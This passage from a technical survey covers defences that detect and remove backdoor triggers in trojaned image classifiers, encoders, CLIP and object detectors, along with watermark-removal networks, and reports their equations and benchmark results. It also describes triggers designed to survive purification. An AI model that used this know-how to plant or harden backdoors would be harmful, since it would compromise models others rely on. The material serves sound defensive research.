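All the figures are accuracies. After BDMAE had processed the pictures, the classifier did worse on clean ones than on stamped ones in the last two datasets. This is probably because a clean picture has no patch to find, so the squares that change the label when removed are the ones containing the main object. BDMAE then redraws part of that object.

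The comparison methods included PatchCleanser, which covers part of the picture with one rectangular mask and then a second, looking for a position where the label becomes stable. On CIFAR-10, it labeled only 43.9% of stamped pictures correctly. Sun and colleagues changed its voting rule for cases where the masks lead to different labels, which raised this to 86.1% but cut accuracy on clean pictures to 57.6%.

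### Sliding one square across the picture

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) hides one square of the image at a time. It is designed for encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Other people use these vectors to build classifiers, which inherit the trojan if an attacker has trojaned the encoder. The investigator can submit pictures to the encoder and read the feature vectors, but has no access to the weights and no clean images.

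For a 32 by 32 pixel picture, TrojanDec moves a 15 by 15 pixel square across it one pixel at a time, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 positions. The square contains random noise, since an attacker who knew its contents could design a trigger to match. At each position, TrojanDec measures how similar the masked picture's feature vector is to that of the unmasked picture.

In one example, most similarities were above 0.9 when the square missed the trigger, and most were below 0.7 when it covered at least a quarter of the trigger. A stamped picture should therefore give two clusters of similarities, and a clean picture only one. TrojanDec decides which by comparing how tightly the similarities cluster with how tightly uniform random numbers would. If it finds two clusters, it takes the masked picture least similar to the original, assumes that the square covers the trigger, and fills the square with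 a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it puts the known pixels back, so only the missing ones change.

Liu and colleagues tested TrojanDec with triggers of 10 by 10 random pixels. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, another set of pictures of everyday objects, TrojanDec reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.43%. It missed 0.40% of stamped pictures and wrongly flagged 1.02% of clean ones, whereas Februus alters every picture. For a classifier of house numbers, the ASR remained at 18.86%, but an encoder with no trojan gave 23.44%, so the remaining errors probably have little to do with the trigger. On the encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Februus gave nearly the same accuracy as TrojanDec but somewhat higher ASRs, such as 3.12% for STL-10 and 8.67% for satellite pictures. TrojanDec also worked on an encoder from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP.

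The square can be too large or too small. If it is too large, almost every position covers part of the trigger, so the second cluster disappears and TrojanDec classifies the picture as clean. Detection began to get worse at around 17 by 17 pixels. A square smaller than the trigger can't remove all of it. Liu and colleagues tried triggers of 16 by 16 pixels with a 15-by-15 square, which leaves at least 31 pixels of the trigger in place. The ASR was 4.39% for STL-10 and 13.44% for satellite pictures, up from 1.13%. Most of the restored pictures no longer received the attacker's label, but all of them still contained part of the trigger.

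### Hiding one object at a time

Squares ignore what is in the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, describe TRIM, which hides whole objects instead. It starts with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines the separate things in a picture without knowing what they are. TRIM then does the following:

1. Discard very small outlines, merge those that overlap heavily, and exclude any that cover more than 25% of the picture, which are likely to be the main object or the background.
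2. Describe each remaining region by a feature vector from a separate network. If the region closely resembles one from an earlier picture, reuse the earlier verdict.
3. Inpaint each of the other regions in turn, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and submit the result to the classifier.
4. Flag every region whose removal changes the label.
5. Go back to the original picture, inpaint all the flagged regions together and classify the result.

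In one example, a patch made the classifier label a stop sign "turn left". TRIM removed each of the four letters and two sections of the pole, one after another, without changing the label. When it removed the patch, the label became "stop".

Like BDMAE, TRIM needs only the predicted label and no clean pictures. The main tests used 3-by-3-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, with the pictures enlarged to 224 by 224, and on ten ImageNet classes. Averaged over five attacks, the ASR fell from 97.94% to 3.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.45% to 5.06% on ImageNet. The starting ASR on ImageNet is low because one of the five attacks worked only 10.46% of the time without any defence. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.89% to 85.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.58% to 76.81% on ImageNet.

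The lowest ASR in these tests was 1.16%, for an attack on CIFAR-10 that stamps training pictures without changing their labels. In that case, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.03% to 82.53%. Some other experiments had lower ASRs, such as 0.55% for a 7-by-7 patch on CIFAR-10 and 0.23% on handwritten digits.

TRIM had a lower average ASR than its three competitors, but not all of them were suited to the task. ShrinkPad just shrinks the picture and pads it at random. ZIP, which purifies the whole image, averaged 35.23% on CIFAR-10. The third, from *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), removes poisoned pictures from a training set before training, so its average of 18.62% is weak evidence of how well a method designed for single pictures could do. The comparison did not include BDMAE or TrojanDec.

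The four repair methods differ in what they require and what they hide:

| Method | Output or access needed | What it hides | What fills the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Februus | The model's weights | The hottest part of the heat map | A GAN trained on similar clean pictures |
| BDMAE | Predicted label | Random sets of 147 squares out of 196 | A masked autoencoder |
| TrojanDec | Feature vector | A sliding square | A diffusion model |
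| TRIM | Predicted label | One outlined region at a time | Neighbouring colours in small pictures, a diffusion model in large ones |

### Several pieces, several triggers and large patches

Hiding one region at a time fails if an image has two triggers and either can cause the misclassification alone. Suppose a stop sign carries two yellow squares, and either is enough to make the classifier output "speed limit". Hiding one square leaves the other in place, so the label doesn't change and TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation, although in their test with two triggers the ASR fell from 91.56% to 3.45%, which suggests that this rarely happened. TRIM can also recognise the stronger trigger by its features once it has identified that trigger in another image.

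BDMAE is less prone to this problem because each random mask hides so much of the image. If each yellow square fits inside one grid square, a mask hides both yellow squares in about 56% of trials.

A trigger that needs all its pieces is easier for TRIM, since removing any one of them changes the label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reduced the ASR from 88.21% to 2.03% for a trigger split into several small parts. Februus also worked on a trigger in two pieces, reducing the ASR from 100% to 0.32%, because a heat map can have more than one hot spot. A single rectangle can't cover pieces in opposite corners without covering most of the picture. This is a problem for PatchCleanser and would be one for TrojanDec, whose designers assume a single patch.

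Input-aware triggers were hard for both BDMAE and TRIM. On CIFAR-10 these triggers are irregular coloured curves, often broken into fragments. The ASR after BDMAE was 10.5% with the smaller autoencoder and 13.0% with the larger one. After TRIM it was 16.34%, TRIM's worst result in that set of tests. TRIM's memory of earlier triggers helps little when no trigger appears twice, and SAM's outlines may not follow a thin, broken line.

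To protect the main object, TRIM never tests a region that covers more than 25% of the picture, and BDMAE never redraws more than 25% of the squares. Both would therefore leave at least part of a larger patch in place. Loosening such limits can lower accuracy on clean pictures. In one test on ImageNet pictures, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the setting that controls the share of candidate regions TRIM may purify from 0.15 to 0.50, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 78.5% to 38.2%. Because TRIM uses size to tell a trigger from the main object, it can treat a large trigger as an object or a small object as a trigger.

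### Optimising a mask for one picture

An investigator with the weights can adjust a mask gradually, as Neural Cleanse does but for a single picture, instead of testing regions one by one. *MROP* (Yang, Noh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that sends pictures by radio. An encoder network turns the picture into a signal, and a decoder network turns the received signal back into a picture. In the trojaned version, a small patch on the input makes the decoder produce a picture the attacker chose.

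The sender has a copy of both networks and can check what the receiver would see. If the output differs too much from the input, the sender treats the picture as stamped. MROP then searches for a mask m that minimises

‖f((1 − m)·x') − (1 − m)·x'‖² + λ·Σm

where x' is the stamped image and f stands for the encoder, the radio channel and the decoder together. The first term is small when the system faithfully reproduces the picture with the masked pixels blacked out. The second is the same kind of size penalty as in Neural Cleanse. The empty mask does badly on the first term, because the trigger still works and the output is the attacker's picture. The full mask incurs the largest possible penalty. A mask that covers just the patch does well on both.

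To get a mask of zeros and ones, MROP gives each pixel value an adjustable number, adds random noise to it and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It makes the curve steeper over 100 rounds, so the mask values start out between 0 and 1 and end up close to one or the other. Then, for another 150 rounds, it keeps the mask fixed and adjusts the pixels inside it so that the system reproduces the rest of the picture well, with an extra term that favours smooth results.

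Here, ASR is the share of outputs closer to the attacker's picture than to the original. On CIFAR-10, with a 4-by-4-pixel patch, MROP cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.00%, whether the patch was in the centre or in a random position. Outside the patch, the output scored 28.43 decibels for the central patch and 24.74 for the random one. The comparison method, which erases the pixels with the largest gradients, left an ASR of at least 52.76% for the central patch and 99.86% in two of its three settings for the random one. MROP kept the ASR below 2% for central patches up to 12 by 12 pixels, or 14% of the picture.

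These results may not carry over to classifiers. The radio system returns a whole picture, which MROP can compare with the input pixel by pixel, but a classifier returns only a label or a list of class probabilities. An investigator would need to replace the first term with one based on the label or probabilities, and would lose most of the information the search relies on.

### What the fill restores

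Even with the right mask, the inpainted pixels under an opaque patch are only a guess, and often several fills suit the surroundings. The German traffic sign dataset has separate classes for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80, which differ only in the first digit. If a patch covers that digit, a 3 and an 8 are both plausible fills. The classifier will then label the sign according to whichever digit the inpainting network drew, and the guess can't be detected from the finished image.

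A realistic fill can score worse than an unrealistic one. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be dark, at 40, or light, at 200. A network that minimises the squared error draws the average, 120, which is wrong by 80 every time, for a mean squared error of 6,400. A network that picks 40 or 200 at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 160 the other half, for a mean squared error of 12,800. Its picture looks sharper, but its PSNR is 3 decibels lower. The loss in Februus pushes the generator towards both kinds of fill, because the sharp fills that its discriminators reward can increase the squared difference.

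Some methods don't try to recover the source. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy want a plausible replacement that suppresses the region's influence, and point out that faithfully reconstructing the stamped picture might bring the trigger back. MROP's loss depends on the pixels inside the mask mainly through their effect on the rest of the output, and doesn't compare them with the true pixels. Yang and colleagues also exclude the patch region when they calculate PSNR.

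An investigator who wants the right label has reason to make the mask slightly too large. For small pictures, TRIM uses an older inpainting method that fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of known pixels nearby. If the mask leaves a thin yellow rim uncovered, that method will spread yellow back into the hole. A slightly larger mask prevents this but removes source pixels the attacker never changed.

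Filling the square with a guess is still usually better than leaving it unfilled. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on three datasets rose from 65.71% to 73.15%, from 37.84% to 60.23% and from 70.29% to 75.44% after the diffusion model filled the square. The gain was largest for house numbers, where a noisy square easily hides a digit. However, the accuracies after filling are identical to those they report elsewhere for clean pictures, so it is unclear how often a restored stamped picture gets its true label.

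### Correct labels from incorrect masks

The main results for Februus, BDMAE, TrojanDec and TRIM are accuracies and ASRs, which depend only on labels, so a method can do well on both with a poor mask. In one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog from Sun and colleagues, the trigger included a red line and a blue line. BDMAE removed the red line and left the blue one, but the classifier labeled the image "dog".

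A standard score for masks divides the area that the recovered and true masks share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. TrojanDec's square covers 225 pixels and its default trigger covers 100, so the score can't exceed 100/225, or 0.44, even when the square covers the whole trigger. BDMAE divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 16-by-16 squares, and a 15-by-15 icon usually straddles four of them. If BDMAE redraws all four, the score is 225/1,024, or 0.22. Both methods can still restore the label, but neither would give an investigator a usable outline of the trigger.

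Yang and colleagues compare a recovered mask with the true one in a single picture, where the two match closely, but one example can't show how often this happens. According to Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, *A Unified Framework for Backdoor Trigger Segmentation* (Xue, Qian and Xu, 2026) aims to find the region itself and introduces the task of locating triggers of many kinds. Researchers who test repair methods could easily score masks as well as labels, since they stamp the triggers themselves and know where each one is.

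## Trained networks that remove overlays or redraw the image

Researchers can also train a network to estimate the source, mask and overlay, using images they have stamped themselves. They have done this on a large scale for visible watermarks, which follow the same formula as stamped triggers. Other methods redraw the whole image without estimating a mask, on the theory that this will preserve an ordinary photograph but remove a trigger.

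### Learning to invert the patch formula

WDNet, the watermark network that uses unstamping, has two stages. In the first, a network estimates whether each pixel has a watermark, along with the watermark's colour and opacity there. WDNet unstamps the pixels that have a watermark and copies the rest from the input. In the second stage, a small network smooths the result, because the estimated colours and opacities can be inconsistent with each other.

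Liu and colleagues trained WDNet on 60,000 photographs carrying 160 coloured logos, with opacities between 0.3 and 0.7, and tested it on 10,000 photographs carrying 40 other logos. They called this collection CLWD. They also used an older collection of mostly grey watermarks. To find out what the formula contributes, they trained a similar network to output the clean photograph directly:

| Network | PSNR, grey | PSNR, coloured | Error inside the watermark, grey | Error inside the watermark, coloured |
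| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prediction | 37.10 | 34.88 | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| Formula, first stage only | 41.85 | 38.99 | 13.8 | 19.1 |
| Full WDNet | 42.33 | 40.19 | 12.4 | 17.5 |

The errors are root mean squares, in brightness levels out of 255. The formula adds more than four decibels, but part of that gain comes from copying the pixels outside the watermark, which the direct network has to redraw. Inside the watermark, the first stage alone reduces the error by 12% for grey marks and 25% for coloured ones. Even the full network is typically wrong by 17.5 levels under a coloured logo, an error that its score of 40 decibels for the whole picture doesn't reflect.

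WDNet did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of watermark. When Liu and colleagues trained it on the grey collection and tested it on the coloured one, the error inside the watermark rose to 41.3 levels. An older network that predicts the clean photograph directly had an error of 38.3 in the same test, so the formula gave no advantage there.

Finding the watermark is also difficult. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Visible Watermark Removal via Self-calibrated Localization and Background Refinement* that predicted masks are often incomplete, perhaps because watermarks vary too much for one fixed detector. Their network, SLBR, makes a rough mask, averages the features of the pixels inside it, and compares every pixel with that average. This can recover parts that the rough mask missed.

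### Opaque and large watermarks

An opaque logo leaves no trace of the pixels beneath it, so *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (Robinette and Johnson, 2025) combines a mask predictor with inpainting. Its method, MorphoMod, takes a mask from an existing watermark network, corrects it with a second network and widens it by a few pixels. A diffusion model then fills the masked area, prompted with the word "Remove."

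Robinette and Johnson tested their method on ImageNet photographs with opaque CLWD logos covering 6% of the picture in one set and 35% in the other. They report an improvement of up to 50.8% over earlier methods, but this figure measures how much the watermarked area changed, not how close it came to the original, so painting the area black could also score well. They chose such measures because the original is usually unavailable. In this experiment, however, they had added the logos themselves and could have compared the results with the originals.

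Some of the fills were plainly wrong. In one picture, the diffusion model drew a dog on a baseball field, and in others it added text. Rewording the prompt barely changed the scores.

The masks were a bigger problem. SLBR's masks scored 0.745 for overlap with the true masks on the translucent CLWD watermarks, but only 0.203 on the smaller, opaque logos from the same collection.

A large translucent watermark leaves some of the source visible. *Bridging Knowledge Gap Between Image Inpainting and Large-Area Visible Watermark Removal* (Leng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts with LaMa, an inpainting network that receives the picture with the watermarked area cut out. A second network looks at the whole picture and estimates (1 − m)·x, the part of the source that still shows through. A third extracts features from this estimate and the original input, and LaMa combines them with its own features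 to fill the hole.

They trained the system on ILAW, a new collection of 60,000 pictures with 1,087 large watermarks, and tested it on 10,000 pictures with 160 others. During training they randomly shrank or enlarged the masks so that users would need to supply only a rough outline. The system scored 26.8 decibels, against 23.9 for WDNet and 26.1 for SLBR. LaMa alone scored 18.0 in this comparison and 23.6 in a separate test of the system's parts, so the source showing through the watermark is clearly useful.

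Leng and colleagues' method improves on SLBR mostly in how the pictures look. The two had almost the same error inside the watermark, 18.0 and 18.1 levels. But when 46 people compared results on 27 real watermarked pictures, Leng and colleagues' method got the most votes for 24 of them. Without a supplied mask, it scored 25.8 decibels, about the same as the best older network.

### From watermarks to triggers

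An investigator could train a network like WDNet on artificial triggers. If the trigger is translucent, the network could use the source that still shows through, as Leng and colleagues' network does. But watermarks are mostly logos and lettering, so a new one will probably resemble those in the training set, whereas a trigger can be a flower, a block of random pixels or a faint pattern over the whole picture. If going from grey logos to coloured ones more than doubles WDNet's error, a trigger unlike anything in the training set could easily increase it further.

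The second difference is in what counts as success. A faint trace of a logo is a blemish, but a faint trace of a trigger may still work. Suppose the network gets the trigger's colours exactly right but estimates the mask as m̂ when it is really m. Unstamping then gives

(x' − m̂·t)/(1 − m̂) = (1 − r)·x + r·t, where r = (m − m̂)/(1 − m̂)

The patch formula also applies here, with a weaker mask. If the true mask is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4, the restored picture still contains the trigger at an opacity of 0.17, which can be enough to activate the trojan. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (*SemPurify*, 2026) blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into small pictures at an opacity of 0.1, and their trojaned classifier gave the attacker's label for 99.6% of them. But they had trained the classifier at that opacity, so a model trained on a stronger trigger might not respond to one this faint.

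Overestimating the mask makes r negative, which leaves a faint negative of the trigger. A classifier is less likely to respond to this negative, so an investigator who only wants the right label should err toward overestimating the mask.

### Why corrupting and redrawing a picture can remove a trigger

Methods that redraw the whole image don't need to find the mask. They damage the image, for example by blurring it, and then repair it with a diffusion model.

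Suppose one pixel of a trigger is white, at level 255, on a grey background of level 100. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood reduces it to (255 + 8 × 100)/9 ≈ 117, so it differs from its surroundings by 17 levels instead of 155. The diffusion model then adds detail typical of that part of a photograph, which is unlikely to be a single white pixel. The outline of a stop sign survives the blur better, and the model has learned from many photographs how to sharpen it. A white patch of 15 by 15 pixels also survives, because the blur leaves its central 13 by 13 pixels completely white.

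ZIP (2023) applies a transformation such as blurring or removing the colour, then redraws the image with a pretrained diffusion model. SampDetox (2024) first adds weak noise to the whole image and removes it. It then compares the images before and after using SSIM to find conspicuous triggers, and adds stronger noise there. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) criticises ZIP for using a fixed strength, which can be too weak to disable the trigger or strong enough to destroy detail that the model needs.

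### SemPurify

SemPurify, from October 2026, is designed to preserve more of the content by describing the picture before blurring it. A separate network, the Recognize Anything Model, produces the description as a list of tags and a set of numerical features. The image generator Stable Diffusion then redraws the picture, guided by the blurred version, the tags and the features.

In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church "dog". The tags for the patched picture included "church", "clock" and "tower" but not "dog". The tagging network had not been trained on the attacker's data, so the patch had no special effect on it. Yu and colleagues have to assume that nobody has trojaned the tagging network too.

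They tested five attacks on three sets of pictures: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Two of the attacks used small patches of random pixels, two blended a pattern into the whole picture, and one was the warping attack WaNet. Each cell gives the average ASR, followed by the average accuracy on stamped pictures:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Imagenette |
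| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 99.89% / 10.08% | 99.77% / 5.90% | 89.92% / 18.82% |
| BDMAE | 40.32% / 45.92% | 26.23% / 65.74% | 35.66% / 44.79% |
| ZIP | 2.73% / 71.71% | 6.77% / 75.29% | 6.61% / 78.79% |
| SampDetox | 0.90% / 74.45% | 5.27% / 46.98% | 29.44% / 59.05% |
| SemPurify | 1.19% / 85.00% | 2.35% / 85.76% | 3.18% / 82.57% |

BDMAE locates a region and then redraws it. Its averages are poor because it can't cut out a trigger that covers the whole picture. Against the Hello Kitty blend, the ASR was still 97% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on traffic signs after BDMAE. On traffic signs stamped with ordinary patches, BDMAE reached an accuracy of 97.72%, compared with 92.77% for SemPurify. An investigator who can see a small patch on a sign therefore has little reason to redraw the rest of the picture.

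For the blended cartoon on Imagenette, using the features raised accuracy on stamped pictures but also raised the ASR. With tags alone, the ASR was 0.31% and accuracy was 60.22%. With features alone, the figures were 6.96% and 72.58%, and with both, 6.11% and 77.65%. The features come from the stamped picture, so they probably carry some of the trigger along with the detail.

Yu and colleagues also protected two other kinds of model. For CLIP, the ASR fell from 98.30% to 0.20% on one set of pictures and from 99.30% to 3.20% on another. For a network that enlarges small pictures, the output's SSIM with the attacker's chosen picture fell from 0.86 to 0.20. On clean inputs, the output's similarity to the correct picture also fell, from 0.89 to 0.78. SemPurify took about half a second per picture, half as long as ZIP took.

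### ODPure and the vote among 45 copies

Object detectors are harder to protect than classifiers, because the repair has to preserve every object in the scene. An attacker can make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that aren't there. ODPure, from September 2026, deals with all three in the same way:

1. Make 45 damaged copies of the picture, using 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at three strengths each.
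2. Repair each copy with a diffusion model.
3. Run the detector on all 45 copies and collect the boxes.
4. Group boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. Discard any that don't belong to a dense enough group, which takes about ten boxes.
5. From each remaining group, keep the box in which the detector had most confidence.

Zeng and colleagues chose this design after finding that some kinds of image damage affect triggers much more than others. Defocus blur disabled their trigger in most pictures, while changes in contrast hardly affected it. Detection of real objects declined more evenly. A real object should therefore be detected in many copies and a false one in only a few. But the method accepts a box found in ten of the 45 copies, so a false box that appears in a quarter of them can still be accepted.

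The standard trigger was a half-transparent chessboard. Zeng and colleagues also tried two triggers meant to defeat the method, a Poké Ball sticker and a plain white square. The ranges cover two detectors and two datasets:

| Attack | ASR before, chessboard | ASR after, chessboard | ASR after, Poké Ball | ASR after, white square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | 87.7–94.6% | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
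| Missing object | 69.3–99.9% | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| False object | 65.1–99.8% | 0.0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure reduced the white square's ASR by over 60%, but the largest reduction in their detailed results is 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%. Their explanation for the weakness is similar to what the blurring example suggests, that a plain square has little fine detail to destroy and the diffusion model may treat what remains as part of the scene. The yellow square on the stop sign is this kind of trigger. SemPurify's good results on patches don't show whether it would remove such a square, because its test patches were random pixels, only 2 by 2 in the small pictures and 9 by 9 in the large ones.

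Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which is higher when they find more of the right objects in the right places. In the most damaging attack, mislabelled objects cut this score from 52.8% to 0.4%. ODPure restored it to 52.0%, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%. ZIP had a similar ASR of 2.8%, but restored mean average precision to only 30.6%.

Both the repair and the vote matter. In the missing-object attack on one dataset, the full method left an ASR of 20.8%, compared with 47.7% for choosing one repaired copy at random and 88.2% for voting on unrepaired copies. The last figure is probably so high because the damage itself hides objects, so too few copies agree that an object is there. The full process takes about 15 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car.

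### What redrawing changes

Redrawing alters pictures that were never stamped. Clean pictures scored 28.1 decibels against the originals after SemPurify, a typical error of 10 levels, and 24.8 after ZIP, an error of about 15. SemPurify also lowered the average accuracy on clean traffic signs from 98.08% to 90.81%. In some of the blended pictures, ZIP visibly altered people, parachutes and statues.

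None of these methods outputs the trigger. An investigator could estimate it by subtracting the redrawn picture from the stamped one. An opaque patch that differs from the sign by 100 levels should stand out against a redrawing error of 10 levels. The same patch at an opacity of 0.1 would change each pixel by only 10 levels, so it couldn't be distinguished from the errors. ODPure doesn't produce one restored picture to subtract, because its final boxes can come from different copies.

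### Asking vision-language models to redraw faces

General-purpose AI models that handle images and text could, in principle, recognise a trigger and redraw the picture without it. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) considered this for face recognition and tested five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on a hundred pictures from each of three collections, two of faces and one of everyday objects. Some of the pictures carried patches or artificial makeup. By majority vote, the models flagged all of these and wrongly flagged at most 5.6% of the clean pictures.

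They were much worse at redrawing. Most got facial features wrong or lost the person's identity, some returned nothing, and some refused to generate faces. None restored an original accurately. These models were from 2025. Newer ones may draw better, but they would still have to guess what a patch had hidden, and a plausible face that looks like someone else is no use for face recognition.

Wahida and colleagues therefore used corrective noise. They adjust the stamped picture's pixels in small steps until a classifier gives the true label, which is an adversarial attack aimed at the right answer. This worked on every flagged picture. However, it requires a classifier trained only on clean pictures and the true label, and an investigator who already has the true label doesn't need to recover it. The noise also need not resemble the reverse of the trigger, because nothing in the procedure pushes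 the pixels towards their original values. In one of the face collections, the most altered pixel in each picture changed by an average of a third of the full brightness range.

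## Solving for source and trigger from several stamped images

Ten stamped images that share a trigger still leave four more unknowns than equations at every pixel, and a trojaned model responds to many patterns besides the stamped trigger. An investigator who has the images, the model and a generative network can add constraints. Each recovered source should look like a photograph and get its true label from the model, the recovered trigger should activate the backdoor on other images, and the sources and trigger should combine to give the stamped images. BEAGLE, by Cheng and colleagues, uses all of these constraints to search for the sources and the trigger together.

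The search needs:

- the trojaned model, including its weights, since it uses gradients;
- ten stamped images that exploit the same backdoor;
- 100 other clean images, none of them the original of a stamped one (for CIFAR-10, ten from each class);
- a GAN already trained on suitable pictures (Cheng and colleagues used StyleGAN, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image);
- the target label and the victim labels.

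### How the search works

At the start, the recovered source and trigger are little better than random. Each round uses the current trigger to improve the sources, and the improved sources to correct the trigger. In the notation below, t̃ and m̃ are the current estimates of the trigger and mask. A round goes like this:

1. Unstamp the current trigger from each stamped image, which gives a rough source x̂ = (x' − m̃·t̃)/(1 − m̃).
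2. Normalise the rough sources by shifting and stretching their pixel values until they have the same mean and standard deviation as the clean images.
3. Redraw each rough source with the GAN. The result, x̃, is the recovered source. The GAN acts as a filter, because it can't easily draw noise that its training pictures never contained.
4. Work out what the trigger must be if x̃ is right. Solving the patch formula for the trigger gives t̃ = (x' − (1 − m̃)·x̃)/m̃.
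5. Stamp the trigger back onto the recovered sources and compare the results with the stamped images.
6. Stamp the trigger onto the 100 clean images as well.
7. Run everything through the model, compare its answers with the labels they should have, and adjust the estimates to reduce the total error.

The steps correct one another. For example, the grey pixel from earlier has a source of 0.30, a trigger of 0.80, a mask of 0.5 and a stamped value of 0.55. Suppose the search begins with a trigger of 0.60 and a mask of 0.3. Unstamping gives a source of 0.53, which the GAN redraws as 0.35 based on the rest of the picture. With that source and a mask of 0.3, the trigger would have to be 1.02, brighter than white, so the mask must be larger. With a mask of 0.5, the trigger is 0.75, close to the true value. The same trigger and mask also have to fit the other nine pictures, whose sources differ at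 this pixel.

Because the investigator doesn't know in advance whether the attacker replaced pixels or blended them, BEAGLE runs a few rounds with each of four models of how the trigger was stamped: a mask of zeros and ones, a mask with the same value everywhere, and two models meant for filters and warps. It keeps the model whose trigger works best on the clean images. For the yellow-square attack (BadNets), the correct model was the mask of zeros and ones, which gave an ASR of 99%, compared with 87% for the constant mask. For the reflection attack, the correct model was the constant mask, which gave 96%, compared with 76% for the mask of zeros and ones. In both cases, the wrong mask still produced triggers that worked on most images.

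Cheng and colleagues offer no proof that the search ends at the true decomposition. The case for it rests on their experiments.

### What each term of the loss rules out

The search minimises

L(M(x̃), y_v) + L(M(x_c'), y_t) + L(M(x̃'), y_t) + α·[LPIPS(x̂, x̃) + ‖x' − x̃'‖]

Here M is the model, L is the cross-entropy, y_v is the victim label and y_t is the target label. The image x_c' is a clean image with the recovered trigger on it, and x̃' is a recovered source with the trigger stamped back on. LPIPS compares two pictures by the features a trained network extracts, so small pixel differences that a person would hardly notice have little effect on it. The last term is the Euclidean distance between the restamped image and the real one. The weight α is normally 100.

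| Term | What it asks for | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L(M(x̃), y_v) | The model gives the recovered source its true label | The empty mask, which leaves the trigger in the source |
| L(M(x_c'), y_t) | The trigger sends clean pictures to the target class | An empty trigger, or a harmless piece of the photograph |
| L(M(x̃'), y_t) | The trigger works on the recovered sources | A restamped image that looks right but no longer activates the trojan |
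| LPIPS(x̂, x̃) | The GAN's picture resembles the unstamped one | A realistic stop sign that is a different stop sign |
| ‖x' − x̃'‖ | Source and trigger combine to give the stamped image | The full mask, and working triggers that nobody stamped |

The label terms for the source and for the clean images express the removal test and the transfer test, respectively, as quantities that a search can gradually reduce. The full mask passes both tests when there is only one stamped image, but it fails here because all ten restamped images would be identical copies of the trigger.

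Requiring the model to assign the restamped sources to the target class adds little once the last term is small, because the restamped images are then almost identical to the stamped ones, which the model already assigns to that class. The requirement probably matters more in the early rounds.

None of these terms directly determines the strength of a translucent mask. For example, if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 in the clean pictures and 0.20 in the stamped ones, this implies a true mask of 0.2. If the search tries 0.1 instead, unstamping gives sources with a standard deviation of 0.20/0.9 = 0.22, and stamping the trigger back on returns exactly 0.20, so the wrong mask fits perfectly. Normalisation rules it out by stretching the sources to 0.25 before the GAN redraws them. Restamping with a mask of 0.1 then gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, which doesn't match the stamped images,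 while a mask of 0.2 gives 0.20, which does. Engineers use the same assumption to correct infrared cameras, and it fails in the same way if the stamped pictures differed in contrast from the clean ones before stamping.

The pixels BEAGLE recovers under an opaque patch are a guess, as they are in Februus, because stamping the trigger back on hides whatever the GAN drew there. Only the realism of the GAN's pictures and the victim label influence those pixels. BEAGLE's loss also has no penalty on mask size, unlike that of Neural Cleanse. This avoids pushing BEAGLE to shrink a large patch, but it can leave faint marks scattered over the rest of the picture.

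### The comparison with Februus

Cheng and colleagues compared BEAGLE with Februus, which cuts out the hottest part of a heat map and fills the hole with a GAN. They ran 30 tests: ten attacks each on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and five each on ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. These are the averages they report:

| Measure | Nothing done | Februus | BEAGLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
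| Restored image, SSIM | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Restored image, PSNR | 21.3 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Restored image, accuracy | – | 38% | 100% |
| Trigger, SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Trigger, PSNR | 21.0 | 16.9 | 23.7 |
| Trigger, ASR | – | 45% | 96% |

For the restored image, "nothing done" is the stamped image's score against its original. For the trigger, it means leaving the trigger off.

By these measures, Februus's output is further from the original than the stamped image it was given, so Februus is a weak baseline. Compared with leaving the stamped image unchanged, BEAGLE raises the SSIM of the image by 0.04 and that of the trigger by 0.06. These gains are much smaller than its lead over Februus.

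The comparison with Februus is also uneven, because Februus works on one image at a time and doesn't use the victim label, the 100 clean images or the other nine stamped images. It is meant to clean images rather than recover the trigger. It also assumes that the trigger is a patch, but most of the 30 tests used other kinds of trigger.

Sorting the results by attack type makes the comparison fairer. The next table averages the tests that fit the patch formula. The patch attacks are the yellow square, the watermark from the neuron-based attack (TrojNN) and a patch that varies from picture to picture (Dynamic). The blend attacks spread reflections, faint stripes (SIG) or a fixed random pattern (Blend) over the whole picture.

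| Measure | Patches: nothing done | Patches: Februus | Patches: BEAGLE | Blends: nothing done | Blends: Februus | Blends: BEAGLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restored image, SSIM | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Restored image, accuracy | – | 70% | 100% | – | 20% | 100% |
| Trigger, SSIM | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
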